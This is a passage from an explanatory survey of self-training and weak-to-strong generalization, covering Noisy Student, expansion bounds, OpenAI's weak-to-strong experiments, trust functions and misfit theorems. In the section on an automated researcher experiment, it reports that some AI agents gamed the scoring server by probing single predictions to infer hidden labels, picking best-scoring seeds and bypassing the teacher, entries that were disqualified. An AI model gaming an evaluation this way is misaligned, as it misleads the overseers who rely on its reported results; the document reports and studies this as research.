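The largest network reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training. As a student, it reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% in three successive rounds, the last a record at the time. Its accuracy on a test set of especially difficult photographs rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. A single round with a teacher and student of the same size raised ImageNet accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

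Much of the gain depended on the noise. In one comparison, the teacher scored 84.0% and its student 85.1%. The student's score fell to 84.6% without distorted photographs and to 84.3% without any noise on the unlabeled data. With only 1.3 million unlabeled photographs, the student without that noise scored 83.2%, slightly below its teacher's 83.3%.

Xie and colleagues give two reasons why noise might help. The first resembles the ensemble explanation of self-distillation. A teacher with its noise switched off behaves like an average of many partial networks, and the student has to match that average. The second is that the student has to give a distorted photograph the label that the teacher gave the clean one. Distorted photographs of two different dogs can look much alike, so if the teacher called the first dog a cat and the second a dog, the student has to disagree with the teacher about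 one of them.

### When copying costs more than correcting

Two photographs are neighbors if mild distortions can make them look almost the same. Suppose the teacher mislabels 200 of 1,000 dog photographs as cats. These 200 have 400 neighbors among the 800 correctly labeled photographs, and these 600 photographs have no other neighbors.

A student that always gives neighbours the same label can copy the teacher's mistakes only by labelling all 600 dogs as cats. It then disagrees with the teacher on 400 photographs, or 40%. If it labels every dog as a dog, it disagrees only on the 200 that the teacher mislabelled, or 20%. Training minimizes disagreement, so the student corrects all the teacher's mistakes.

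With other numbers, the same student makes things worse:

| Teacher's error | Correctly labeled neighbors of the mistakes | Disagreement if the student copies | Disagreement if it corrects | Student's error after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 of 800 | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 100 of 800 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 40% | 300 of 600 | 30% | 40% | 70% |

Let α be the teacher's error and c the share of correctly labeled inputs that are neighbors of a mistake. Copying the teacher's mistakes produces disagreement of c(1 − α), and correcting them produces disagreement of α, so correcting produces less when c is above α/(1 − α). That threshold is 25% for a teacher with 20% error and 67% for one with 40%.

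A student can also copy some mistakes and correct others. Suppose 30 of the 200 mislabeled dogs are wearing costumes and have only 10 correctly labeled neighbors. If the student copies these 30 mistakes and mislabels the 10 neighbors too, it disagrees with 10 training labels. Correcting the mistakes would mean disagreeing with 30, so the student copies them. Every sizeable group of mistakes therefore needs many correctly labeled neighbors, not just the mistakes as a whole. If a systematic error affects an isolated kind of input, the student will copy it.

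### Expansion

Expansion makes this requirement precise. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) introduced it to replace co-training's assumption of independent views. In that paper's version, each view's classifier either confidently labels an input positive or makes no prediction. When exactly one classifier is confident about a positive input, the other can learn from it. Expansion requires the share of positive inputs on which this happens to be at least ε times the smaller of the share on which both are confident and the share on which neither is.

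For example, suppose that positive web pages form many equal clusters according to their text and many others according to their links. If the views are independent, every text cluster overlaps with every link cluster, and one labeled cluster is enough to label all the others in a single step. Expansion can hold even if each cluster overlaps with only three in the other view, as long as no group of clusters is nearly cut off. Labels then spread over several rounds, which gives a reason for the repeated rounds in the original co-training experiment. The number of rounds needed is at most proportional to

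(1/ε) × [log(1/final error) + 1/initial coverage]

where initial coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one classifier starts out confident.

This theorem requires classifiers that are never wrong when they are confident. Balcan and colleagues also roughly analysed what happens when the two views contradict each other on a few inputs. At first, coverage grows exponentially while label accuracy falls slowly. After the classifiers have covered most of the positive inputs, the wrong labels keep spreading and accuracy falls quickly.

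Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, extended the idea to teachers that make mistakes and students that are deep networks. A class has (a, c)-expansion if every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class satisfies

P(neighborhood of V) ≥ min(c × P(V), 1)

where P is the share of the class and the neighborhood includes V itself. In the first dog example, the 200 mislabeled photographs have a neighborhood of 600, so c is 3 for that set.

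Their theorem requires the teacher's error to be below one third in every class. Sets up to the size of the teacher's worst error rate must expand by a factor c above 3. Training has to minimize a weighted sum of the student's disagreement with the teacher and its inconsistency, the share of inputs whose label changes under some permitted distortion. Then

student's error ≤ 2t/(c − 1) + 2cμ/(c − 1)

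where t is the teacher's error and μ is the share of inputs that a permitted distortion can turn into a different true class.

The first term follows from a counting argument. Take two classes with μ = 0 and a perfectly consistent student. Let v be the share of inputs on which the student repeats the teacher's mistakes. These inputs have a neighborhood of at least cv. The teacher got at most t of that neighborhood wrong, so it got at least cv − t right, and the student mislabels all of those. The true labels are also consistent and disagree with the teacher on a share t, so the best-fitting student disagrees on no more than t. Its disagreements are its new mistakes plus the t − v mistakes it corrected, so it has at most v new mistakes. Therefore cv − t ≤ v, which gives v ≤ t/(c − 1), and the student's total error is at most 2t/(c − 1).

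In the bound, c can't exceed one divided by the teacher's highest error rate on any class, because no neighborhood is larger than the whole class. The lowest student error the bound can guarantee is 10% for a teacher with 20% error in every class, 2.2% for one with 10% error, and 0.5% for one with 5%. When the errors were random flips, even a teacher that was wrong 40% of the time could train a nearly perfect student.

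Stronger distortions enlarge the neighborhoods and so increase c, but they may also increase μ. For example, if a crop removes the dog from a photograph, the label should change. With c = 5, each percentage point of μ adds 2.5 points to the bound.

Expansion is a property of all the inputs that could occur, not just the training set. Wei and colleagues prove that it holds for clouds of normally distributed points. In one of their examples, in 10,000 dimensions, points are neighbors if they are within 0.01 of each other, but two random points from the same cloud are typically about 1.4 apart, so almost no training example has a neighbor in the training set. The theory relies on the network to generalize its consistency on the training examples to the inputs between them. To test this account, Wei and colleagues used an image generator that can produce a continuous range of images. They found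 correctly classified neighbors for misclassified images among everything the generator could produce, but the nearest correctly classified images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

If sets of up to half a class also expand, even by a factor only slightly above 1, the teacher is needed only to match names to classes. Without a teacher, a sufficiently consistent classifier that uses every label often enough will still separate the true classes, with an error of at most a constant times μ. Co-training with independent views had a similar property.

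### From a weak classifier to a nearly optimal one

The expansion theorems describe the best-fitting student but not how training finds it. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, analyzed a training procedure on simpler data. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs form clouds centered at μ and −μ (μ is a vector here). Each cloud is densest at its center, spreads equally in every direction and has no heavy tails.

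A linear classifier starts with initial weights and labels a batch of unlabeled inputs. It then adjusts its weights so that these inputs lie further from the boundary, on the side where it just put them, and rescales the weights to length one. It repeats this with each new batch.

Although the classifier already agrees perfectly with its own labels, it still moves, contrary to the copying argument, because the loss also depends on each input's distance from the boundary. Turning the boundary towards the gap between the clouds leaves fewer inputs close to it and lowers the loss. Without rescaling, the classifier could lower its loss just by increasing all its weights.

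If the initial classifier's error is below a certain constant, about d/ε² unlabeled inputs are enough to get within ε of the lowest possible error, where d is the number of dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the clouds are far enough apart, a number of labeled examples proportional to d is enough to train the initial classifier. Getting ten times closer to the lowest possible error therefore takes about a hundred times as many unlabeled inputs but no more labeled ones.

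For two Gaussian clouds, the constant in the proof is at most about 0.16%, so the "weak" classifier must already be right more than 99.8% of the time. Such a classifier can still have room to improve. If the centers are eight standard deviations apart, a boundary tilted by 42 degrees has an error of about 0.15%, while the best boundary's error is 0.003%. Self-training may well work from worse starting points than the proof allows. Frei and colleagues also point out that clustering methods can separate Gaussian clouds without any labels and with fewer inputs than self-training needs, and they don't claim that self-training is the best method for such data.

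### Wrong labels and missing labels

Teachers that are rules or cautious models often leave some inputs unlabelled. In Wei and colleagues' theorem, these inputs can only count as mistakes, so the theorem no longer applies if the teacher skips a third of a class. Lang and colleagues proved separate bounds for pseudolabel correction, where the student is more accurate than the teacher on inputs the teacher labelled, and coverage expansion, where the student does well on inputs the teacher left unlabelled.

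For the first effect, take the inputs in one class that the teacher labeled, and let α be its error on them. Consider any large enough set of correctly labeled inputs on which the student is also right and consistent. The neighbors of this set must include a share of the teacher's mistakes at least c times as large as the set's share of the correctly labeled inputs. Right answers can then spread to the mislabeled inputs. If D is the student's disagreement with the teacher and N is the share of inputs on which the student is inconsistent, then

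student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αN/(1 − 2α)

The bound applies only if the student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the inputs. "Large enough" means a share greater than q, for some q less than ¾(1 − 2α).

With α = 20%, c = 1, D = 22% and a fully consistent student, the bound is 12%. A tighter version in the same paper gives (22 − 20)/60, or 3.3%, which is the Angluin-Laird identity solved for the student's error. Blum and Mitchell's independent views meet these conditions. If neighbors are pages with the same link words, a student that reads only links is automatically consistent, and c is 1.

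A lower D improves the bound, but the bound does not apply to an exact copy of the teacher. Such a copy gives the teacher's mistakes different labels from their correctly labelled neighbours, so it is inconsistent on too many inputs.

For inputs without labels, the bound for a consistent student is

student's error ≤ (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

or q, if that is larger. It requires the unlabeled inputs to have enough neighbors among both the teacher's correct labels and its mistakes, and D must be below c(1 − q − α). A student that is wrong about many unlabeled inputs must also be wrong about their correctly labeled neighbors, and this increases its disagreement with the teacher. Low disagreement on the labeled inputs is therefore evidence of low error on the others. With α = 20%, c = 0.8 and D = 22%, the error on unlabeled inputs is at most 12.5%, provided that q is no larger.

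### Most neighbors instead of all

In Wei and colleagues' theorem, an input counts as inconsistent if even one permitted distortion changes the student's answer. Neural networks have difficulty passing this test, because an adversary can often change their answers with a tiny, well-chosen change to the input. Nearly every input might fail, which would make the guarantee useless. Yet students surpass their teachers without special training against such attacks.

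Lang and colleagues require the student to be consistent only on average. If the student gives a random input and a random neighbour of that input different labels 1% of the time, then at most 10% of inputs can be labelled differently from more than a tenth of their neighbours. Only these inputs count towards N, and at α = 20% they add at most 6.7 percentage points to the first bound.

In exchange, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion. Each pair of neighbors forms a link, weighted by how common the two inputs are. A set's neighborhood must stay large no matter which tenth of the set's links, by weight, is removed. The student's inconsistencies break at most a tenth of the links from the inputs that pass the test, so its answers still spread along the remaining links to enough other inputs. Ordinary expansion would not be enough, because a few light links might connect a set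 to most of its neighborhood, and the student could break those links.

### Testing expansion on movie reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on the movie-review rule that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". A student that weighs individual words can copy this rule without learning anything about reviews that contain neither word. To avoid this, they trained a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers.

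Lang and colleagues treated paraphrases as neighbors. For each mislabeled review, a language model wrote a paraphrase without the misleading word, and GPT-4 then reworded a sentence to include the word that would produce the right label. They trained many classifiers on different samples, measured the expansion for each classifier's correct answers and took the lowest value. The table shows the results for reviews that the rule labeled, and the student's error is from the worst of five runs.

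| True class | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would improve on the teacher for negative reviews. It guaranteed no improvement for positive reviews, and the student made none. Averaged over the two classes, error fell only from 22% to 19.5%. On reviews that the rule had left unlabeled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews (the bound was 37%) and 29% for positive ones (the bound was 33%).

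The simple threshold α/(1 − α) leads to the same conclusions. The neighbours of the teacher's mistakes covered 17% of the correctly labelled negative reviews, above the threshold of 12%. For positive reviews they covered 32%, well below the threshold of 49%.

This is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset with two classes. Testing every possible subset for expansion is coNP-complete, so no fast method is known, and testing only a sample of classifiers can miss the one with the lowest expansion. The bounds in the table also match the tighter formula with N at or close to zero. If the student often changed its answer between paraphrases, the guarantees would be weaker.

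Expansion plausibly explains why distorted inputs helped Noisy Student and why a student can correct mistakes that are not random. It doesn't predict how large the gain will be on a new task. The measured expansion could change considerably depending on what counts as a neighbour. Consistency is easy to check without labels, but a student that gives every input the same label is perfectly consistent. Measuring expansion requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and anyone with enough true labels for that could use them to measure the student's gain directly.

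## The weak-to-strong experiments, 2023 to 2026

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured students' gains directly, on tasks with true labels that the students never saw. They ran the experiments because developers steer language models with human judgments, and people may be unable to judge the work of models much more capable than they are. A small model, the teacher, stood in for the human, and a large model, the student, stood in for the future system. The experiments also tested the older theory with teachers whose mistakes nobody had designed.

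All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. The computation used to pretrain them on general text spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each language task, Burns and colleagues did the following:

1. Split the labeled examples in half, and fine-tune a small model on the true labels of one half. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the other half with its class probabilities.
3. Fine-tune a larger model on the teacher's labels. This model is the student.
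4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels to find the ceiling.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used three kinds of task. The first drew on 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions with balanced classes. In the second, the model had to find the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modeling, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred, using data from OpenAI's work on ChatGPT.

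| Task | PGR after ordinary training | PGR as the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | Above 20% even for very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Roughly constant |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing, but by widely varying amounts. In chess, when the student was much larger than the teacher, it helped to train models of intermediate size in between, each labeling puzzles for the next larger one. The same procedure gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

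### Teachers of equal accuracy with different mistakes

In one of the paper's appendices, Burns and colleagues directly tested whether the structure of errors matters as much as their number. They took a dataset of science questions and recorded how a mid-sized language model represented each one internally, as a long list of numbers. Every teacher and student was a linear classifier on those numbers. A teacher used only the first k of them, and its student used more. The student could therefore reproduce its teacher exactly by giving the extra numbers zero weight.

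The teachers learned from 10,000 examples with true labels, and the students from 13,000 more that the teachers had labeled. The students hardly improved on their teachers. They also agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had learned some of the teachers' mistakes. The copying was not quite perfect, probably because the data was finite and training lightly penalized large weights.

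Burns and colleagues then replaced the teachers' labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match each teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

In a third version, they took the labels of a teacher that used 300 numbers and flipped some at random. The students' accuracy ended up close to that of the labels before the flips. Suppose the teacher is right 80% of the time and 20% of its labels are then flipped. The labels are now right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A student that reaches 80% accuracy is 12 percentage points more accurate than its labels, but it still makes the teacher's mistakes.

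The older theory predicts these results. Random flips preserve the ranking of hypotheses, so the student learns the function that produced the labels before they were flipped. That function was the truth in the second version and another fallible model in the third. The agreement is reassuring but not surprising, because linear classifiers on fixed features are close to the setting of the original theorems.

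In a further experiment with full fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each language dataset, all with the same error rate as a real teacher. One set had random errors, another had errors on the longest questions, and a third had errors on the questions easiest for the ceiling model. The students' results differed greatly from set to set. The students quickly learned the errors on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. With a real teacher's labels, the students often improved at first, then began to learn the teacher's errors.

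They also made the teacher's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the teacher's answer. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The student and the share of wrong labels stayed the same, and the only change was that the student could now predict each error from its input.

### How much the students copied

The real teachers fell between these extremes. On language tasks, students usually agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. The identity for disagreement implies that more than half of such a student's mistakes are also its teacher's, so the teacher's mistakes don't act as noise for the student.

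Students could start to copy the teacher's errors before they had seen any example twice. In reward modeling with a wide gap between teacher and student, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. These students must have been learning regularities in the teacher's mistakes, rather than memorizing individual labels as the image networks in earlier experiments did.

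Stopping training at the best step would therefore help. On the language tasks, when Burns and colleagues stopped at the step with the highest accuracy on true labels, PGR was about 15 points higher than when they let training finish, and about 10 points higher than when they chose the step by agreement with the teacher's labels. In reward modeling, the improvement was around 5 points. Someone with only the teacher's labels can't use this method, but the results give a rough idea of how much performance the student loses by copying the teacher.

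Larger students agreed less with their teachers than smaller students did, and on language tasks the difference was greatest where the teacher was wrong. The classical theory doesn't predict this, since a larger model can represent more functions and should therefore find its teacher easier to copy. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. If so, what a student learned in pretraining matters more here than the number of functions it can represent.

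Students that disagreed more with their teachers were not always more accurate. In the chess experiments, larger student models also agreed less with their teachers, but when the teachers were the smallest models, the students' accuracy hardly rose with size. A chess position has many possible moves, so a student can avoid its teacher's bad move and choose another bad one.

A student may also learn more than its answers show. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on the original large model's features, and it reached 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, noticeably better than the student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made it easier for a linear classifier to recover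 the right answers from the student's features.

### Old remedies and a confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried several established remedies for label noise. One of them, generalized cross-entropy, is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, and it did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Such losses protect against label errors that are unrelated to the input, but these teachers' errors were partly predictable from the input.

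Adding random noise to the teacher's labels made them harder to copy early in training but did not improve the final results. This is expected, because an exact copy of the teacher still fits the flipped labels best, as in the experiment with the 300-number teacher.

Making the student give consistent answers to paraphrases of a question, as expansion theory would suggest, did not help on the few datasets tested. A stronger penalty on the weights and randomly switching off parts of the network did not help either. These were preliminary trials without careful tuning, so the methods may still have some value.

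The most successful method on the language tasks was an added loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. It amounts to training the student on a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the right answer is "yes". The teacher gives it a probability of 40% and the student gives it 70%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 40%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 85%, so training raises the student's probability for "yes" despite the teacher's label. If the student had been wrong, the same loss would have strengthened its mistake.

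The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels have the most influence at the start. Its final value is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff for rounding varies so that half of each batch counts as "yes". This adjustment relies on knowing that the classes are balanced, and Burns and colleagues found that it mattered a great deal in a few cases.

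For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but with small students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The loss reduced students' agreement with their teachers mainly where the teachers were wrong. In the most successful cases, students agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels they had trained on, so they repeated fewer than half of their teachers' mistakes. When every question included the teacher's answer, average PGR was only about 5%, although a few tasks still showed a clear gain.

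This loss is a form of self-training, and it depends on the student's predictions being better than its teacher's where they disagree. That was apparently true of large language models on standard language tasks. For reward modeling, the most useful addition Burns and colleagues made was to first train the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any information about which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, and combining it with stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to between 30% and 40%.

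### What the students already knew

Pretraining may have made these gains artificially easy to achieve. The GPT-4 models' pretraining text probably contained questions much like those in the tests, with correct answers. If so, the teacher's labels may only have elicited what the student had already learned from human-written text.

As a partial reply, Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image network from 2012, which labeled 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The students were linear classifiers trained on the features of DINO networks, which learn from images without labels.

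| Network behind the student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Since pretraining had shown these networks no class labels at all, a student can beat its teacher without having seen the answers. It does seem to need useful features. (The two rows also illustrate a weakness of PGR, since the student with the larger gain has the lower score.)

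Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how the effect changes during pretraining. They used 154 versions of one language model with about 7 billion parameters and 317 of another, saved at different stages. For each version, they trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen features, using preference labels from a teacher model with about 1 billion parameters. Students based on the earliest versions (roughly the first 15 in one model family) did not beat their teachers. Students based on later versions did, and their accuracy eventually leveled off and fluctuated.

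Success also correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could predict the right answers from the features. The design nearly guarantees this correlation, because the students were linear classifiers on the same features. The early failures may also provide little evidence about weak labels, because a student with poor features might have done worse than the teacher even with true labels. Yao and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model.

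PGR also doesn't measure how well the student would do without fine-tuning. On chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same models before fine-tuning. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data included many chess games, so training on those teachers' labels had reduced skill the students already had. On seven language tasks, giving the largest models five correctly labeled examples in the prompt often worked about as well as fine-tuning them on all the true labels, so a few correct labels may be about as useful as thousands of weak ones.

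This objection does not apply to all of the gains. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, the students averaged only 75.1% accuracy before training, which was below their teachers' average. After training, they were more accurate than their teachers and more accurate than they had been before, so the labels clearly contributed something.

### Replication and the similarity of errors

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other 4, all the models were nearly perfect.

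The improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues also found little effect for models of about this size. Retraining a fresh student on the first student's labels brought no consistent improvement. Removing the tenth of the labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier built on the student's features did worse than keeping them all. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all that a student of this size knows about these tasks.

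The gains also differed a great deal between tasks, which Burns and colleagues had left unexplained. Goel and colleagues tested whether the similarity of the two models' errors could explain this variation. Before training, they calculated a measure that is zero when two models agree as often as their accuracies would imply if their mistakes were independent, and positive when they agree more often.

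Students improved more when their errors were less similar to their teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. This fits the co-training result that a teacher's independent mistakes act as noise. However, much of the correlation came from differences in accuracy. It fell to −0.35, still statistically significant, after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student. They also point out that a correlation does not establish a cause.

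The students avoided most of their teachers' mistakes that they were able to avoid. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the same student model got right when trained on true labels, students trained on the fallible teachers' labels were right 71.9% of the time.

If similarity does limit the gain, students may be less able to surpass their teachers as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

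### Learning which labels to trust

Burns and colleagues also tried to filter out the teacher's worst labels by training the student only on those the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a better filter, a small neural network called a trust function that estimates the probability that a teacher's answer is right. Its input is the teacher's internal state at the end of the answer, which may contain signs of a mistake that the teacher's stated confidence doesn't reveal. The trust function learns from questions with known answers, but these can come from a different dataset. For instance, a trust function trained on one collection of multiple-choice questions can filter the teacher's answers to another.

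The student then trains only on the answers with the highest scores. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of students trained on the same number of randomly chosen teacher labels and the same number of true labels.

| Task and models (parameters) | Teacher | Student before training | Random teacher labels | Trusted teacher labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion) | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
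| General knowledge, OLMo2 (1 to 13 billion) | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 (1.7 to 8 billion) | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion) | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 (1 to 13 billion) | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Students trained on trusted labels matched or beat those trained on true labels in six of eight pairings on general knowledge and five of eight on chess. However, the larger OLMo2 students did much worse on chess with trusted labels than with true ones.

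The table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. On general knowledge, the Qwen3 student was already far ahead of its teacher before training and would have had a PGR of 78%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's. In mathematics, random teacher labels gave most of the improvement, so the filter contributed little in that pairing.

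In chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the largest student reached 44.1% accuracy when trained on the teacher's labels that a filter trusted, compared with 39.9% when trained on true labels for randomly chosen puzzles. About 95% of the trusted labels were correct, although the teacher solved only 7% of test puzzles. Replacing the remaining wrong labels with the official answers lowered the student's accuracy slightly, to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept. According to a strong chess program, 66% of the trusted moves that the dataset counted as wrong still led to a forced win.

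The filter's preference for easier puzzles was only part of the explanation. Randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty helped small students and slightly hurt the largest ones. The student also has to generalize to the harder puzzles that the filter left out, a problem Lang and colleagues studied as coverage expansion. This can fail. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with true labels, the models improved on average but did no better on hard puzzles than before training.

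Trust functions can also work in a chain, with each student becoming the next teacher. A chain of Qwen3 models raised the largest student's chess accuracy from 44.1% to 48.2%, while a chain without filtering reached 39.1%. The method still needs some true labels, and the filters worked poorly when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### An automated search for better methods

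In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 search for weak-to-strong methods. These agents could write code and run their own experiments, and they shared their findings. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred. The agents could submit predictions to a server that returned their PGR.

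Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, working about 800 combined hours at a cost of roughly $18,000.

Several of their methods combine older ideas. One, with a PGR of 78%, resembles Dawid and Skene's procedure with the untrained student as a second labeler:

1. Ask the untrained student for its preference several times, with different wordings and with the two responses in both orders.
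2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong, depending on its confidence, the student's preference and how steady that preference is.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's preference to get a new probability for each answer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Agreement between only two labelers isn't enough to determine both of their error rates, so this method depends on the untrained student's labels being fairly accurate. Another method reached 93%, partly by rewarding answers that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. A third reached 75% by keeping the half of the labels that best fit the student's own features, including labels shared by similar examples. A consistent mistake by the teacher could pass this filter as easily as a correct pattern.

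The score of 97% needs some caution because the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the true labels guided their choice of method even though they could not see them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents exploited the scoring more directly, by changing one prediction at a time to infer its true label from the change in score, or by keeping whichever random starting point scored best. On mathematics, an agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each problem. On programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

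Tests on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on programming, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The researchers adjusted the method's settings for the new tasks but otherwise left it unchanged. The second-best method reached 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on programming.

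Wen and colleagues also tried the method that estimates the teacher's errors on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been due to chance. Anthropic's announcement says this was a test of the most effective method, but the technical account says it was the method with a PGR of 78%. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it only for a one-word choice between two responses, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have revealed more of what it knew.

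## Exact theories of the gain, 2024 to 2026

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers, and on language tasks they usually gained more. They had no formula connecting the two. Charikar and colleagues proved one for students that predict numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule. In this setting, a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its teacher's labels. The theorem is

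student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible fit to unlimited teacher labels, and that the student's hypothesis class contains the truth and is convex. A class is convex if every weighted average of two of its functions also belongs to it. Unlike most earlier theorems, this one assumes nothing about how the teacher makes its mistakes.

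### Projection onto a convex set

With only two inputs, a function is a pair of predictions, or a point in the plane. Errors in this example are sums of squared differences rather than averages. The truth is (3, 0) and the teacher's labels are (2, 1). The student can represent only functions that are zero on the second input, which form the horizontal axis, so it learns (2, 0), the point on that axis closest to the teacher. The teacher's error is 1² + 1² = 2, the student's error is 1, and the misfit is 1. The three points form a right triangle, so the theorem in this case is Pythagoras's theorem.

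The general proof calls the teacher w, the student f and the truth t. A small step of size s from f towards t stays inside the class, because the class is convex. Since f is already the closest point to w, the step can't bring the student closer:

−2s⟨w − f, t − f⟩ + s²‖t − f‖² ≥ 0

Here ‖·‖² is the average square of a function and ⟨·,·⟩ the average product of two. Dividing by s and letting s shrink to zero shows that ⟨w − f, t − f⟩ is at most zero, so the angle at f is at least a right angle. Therefore

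‖w − t‖² = ‖w − f‖² + ‖f − t‖² − 2⟨w − f, t − f⟩ ≥ ‖w − f‖² + ‖f − t‖²

The teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error. If the class is linear, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. The gain can exceed the misfit when the class is not linear. For example, a student limited to points on the axis from 2.5 upwards would choose (2.5, 0), with a misfit of 1.25 and a gain of 1.75.

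Charikar and colleagues take their geometry from an optimization textbook. Their contribution was to treat fine-tuning on weak labels as a projection and to measure the gain by the distance between the weak labels and their projection.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the class contains the truth. If the truth were (3, 1) instead of (3, 0), the same teacher would have an error of 1 and the same student an error of 2. The misfit would still be 1, but it would be the amount by which the student is worse than the teacher. The teacher's labels are the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from them which case applies.

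### How well misfit predicted gains

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial tasks. The teacher network had two layers and the student had eight. Both had learned representations of the data by training on related tasks, and each trained only a final linear layer on the new task. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When the researchers swapped the networks' roles, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same reversal happened without a swap when they gave both networks too little data to learn good representations, because the larger network then learned the worse one. A "strong" student in this theory is one with a better representation, which need not be the larger model.

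They also used a large pretrained network to predict properties of molecules, training it on labels from eight much smaller networks. The table gives five of the results for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat.

| Width of the teacher | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
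| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

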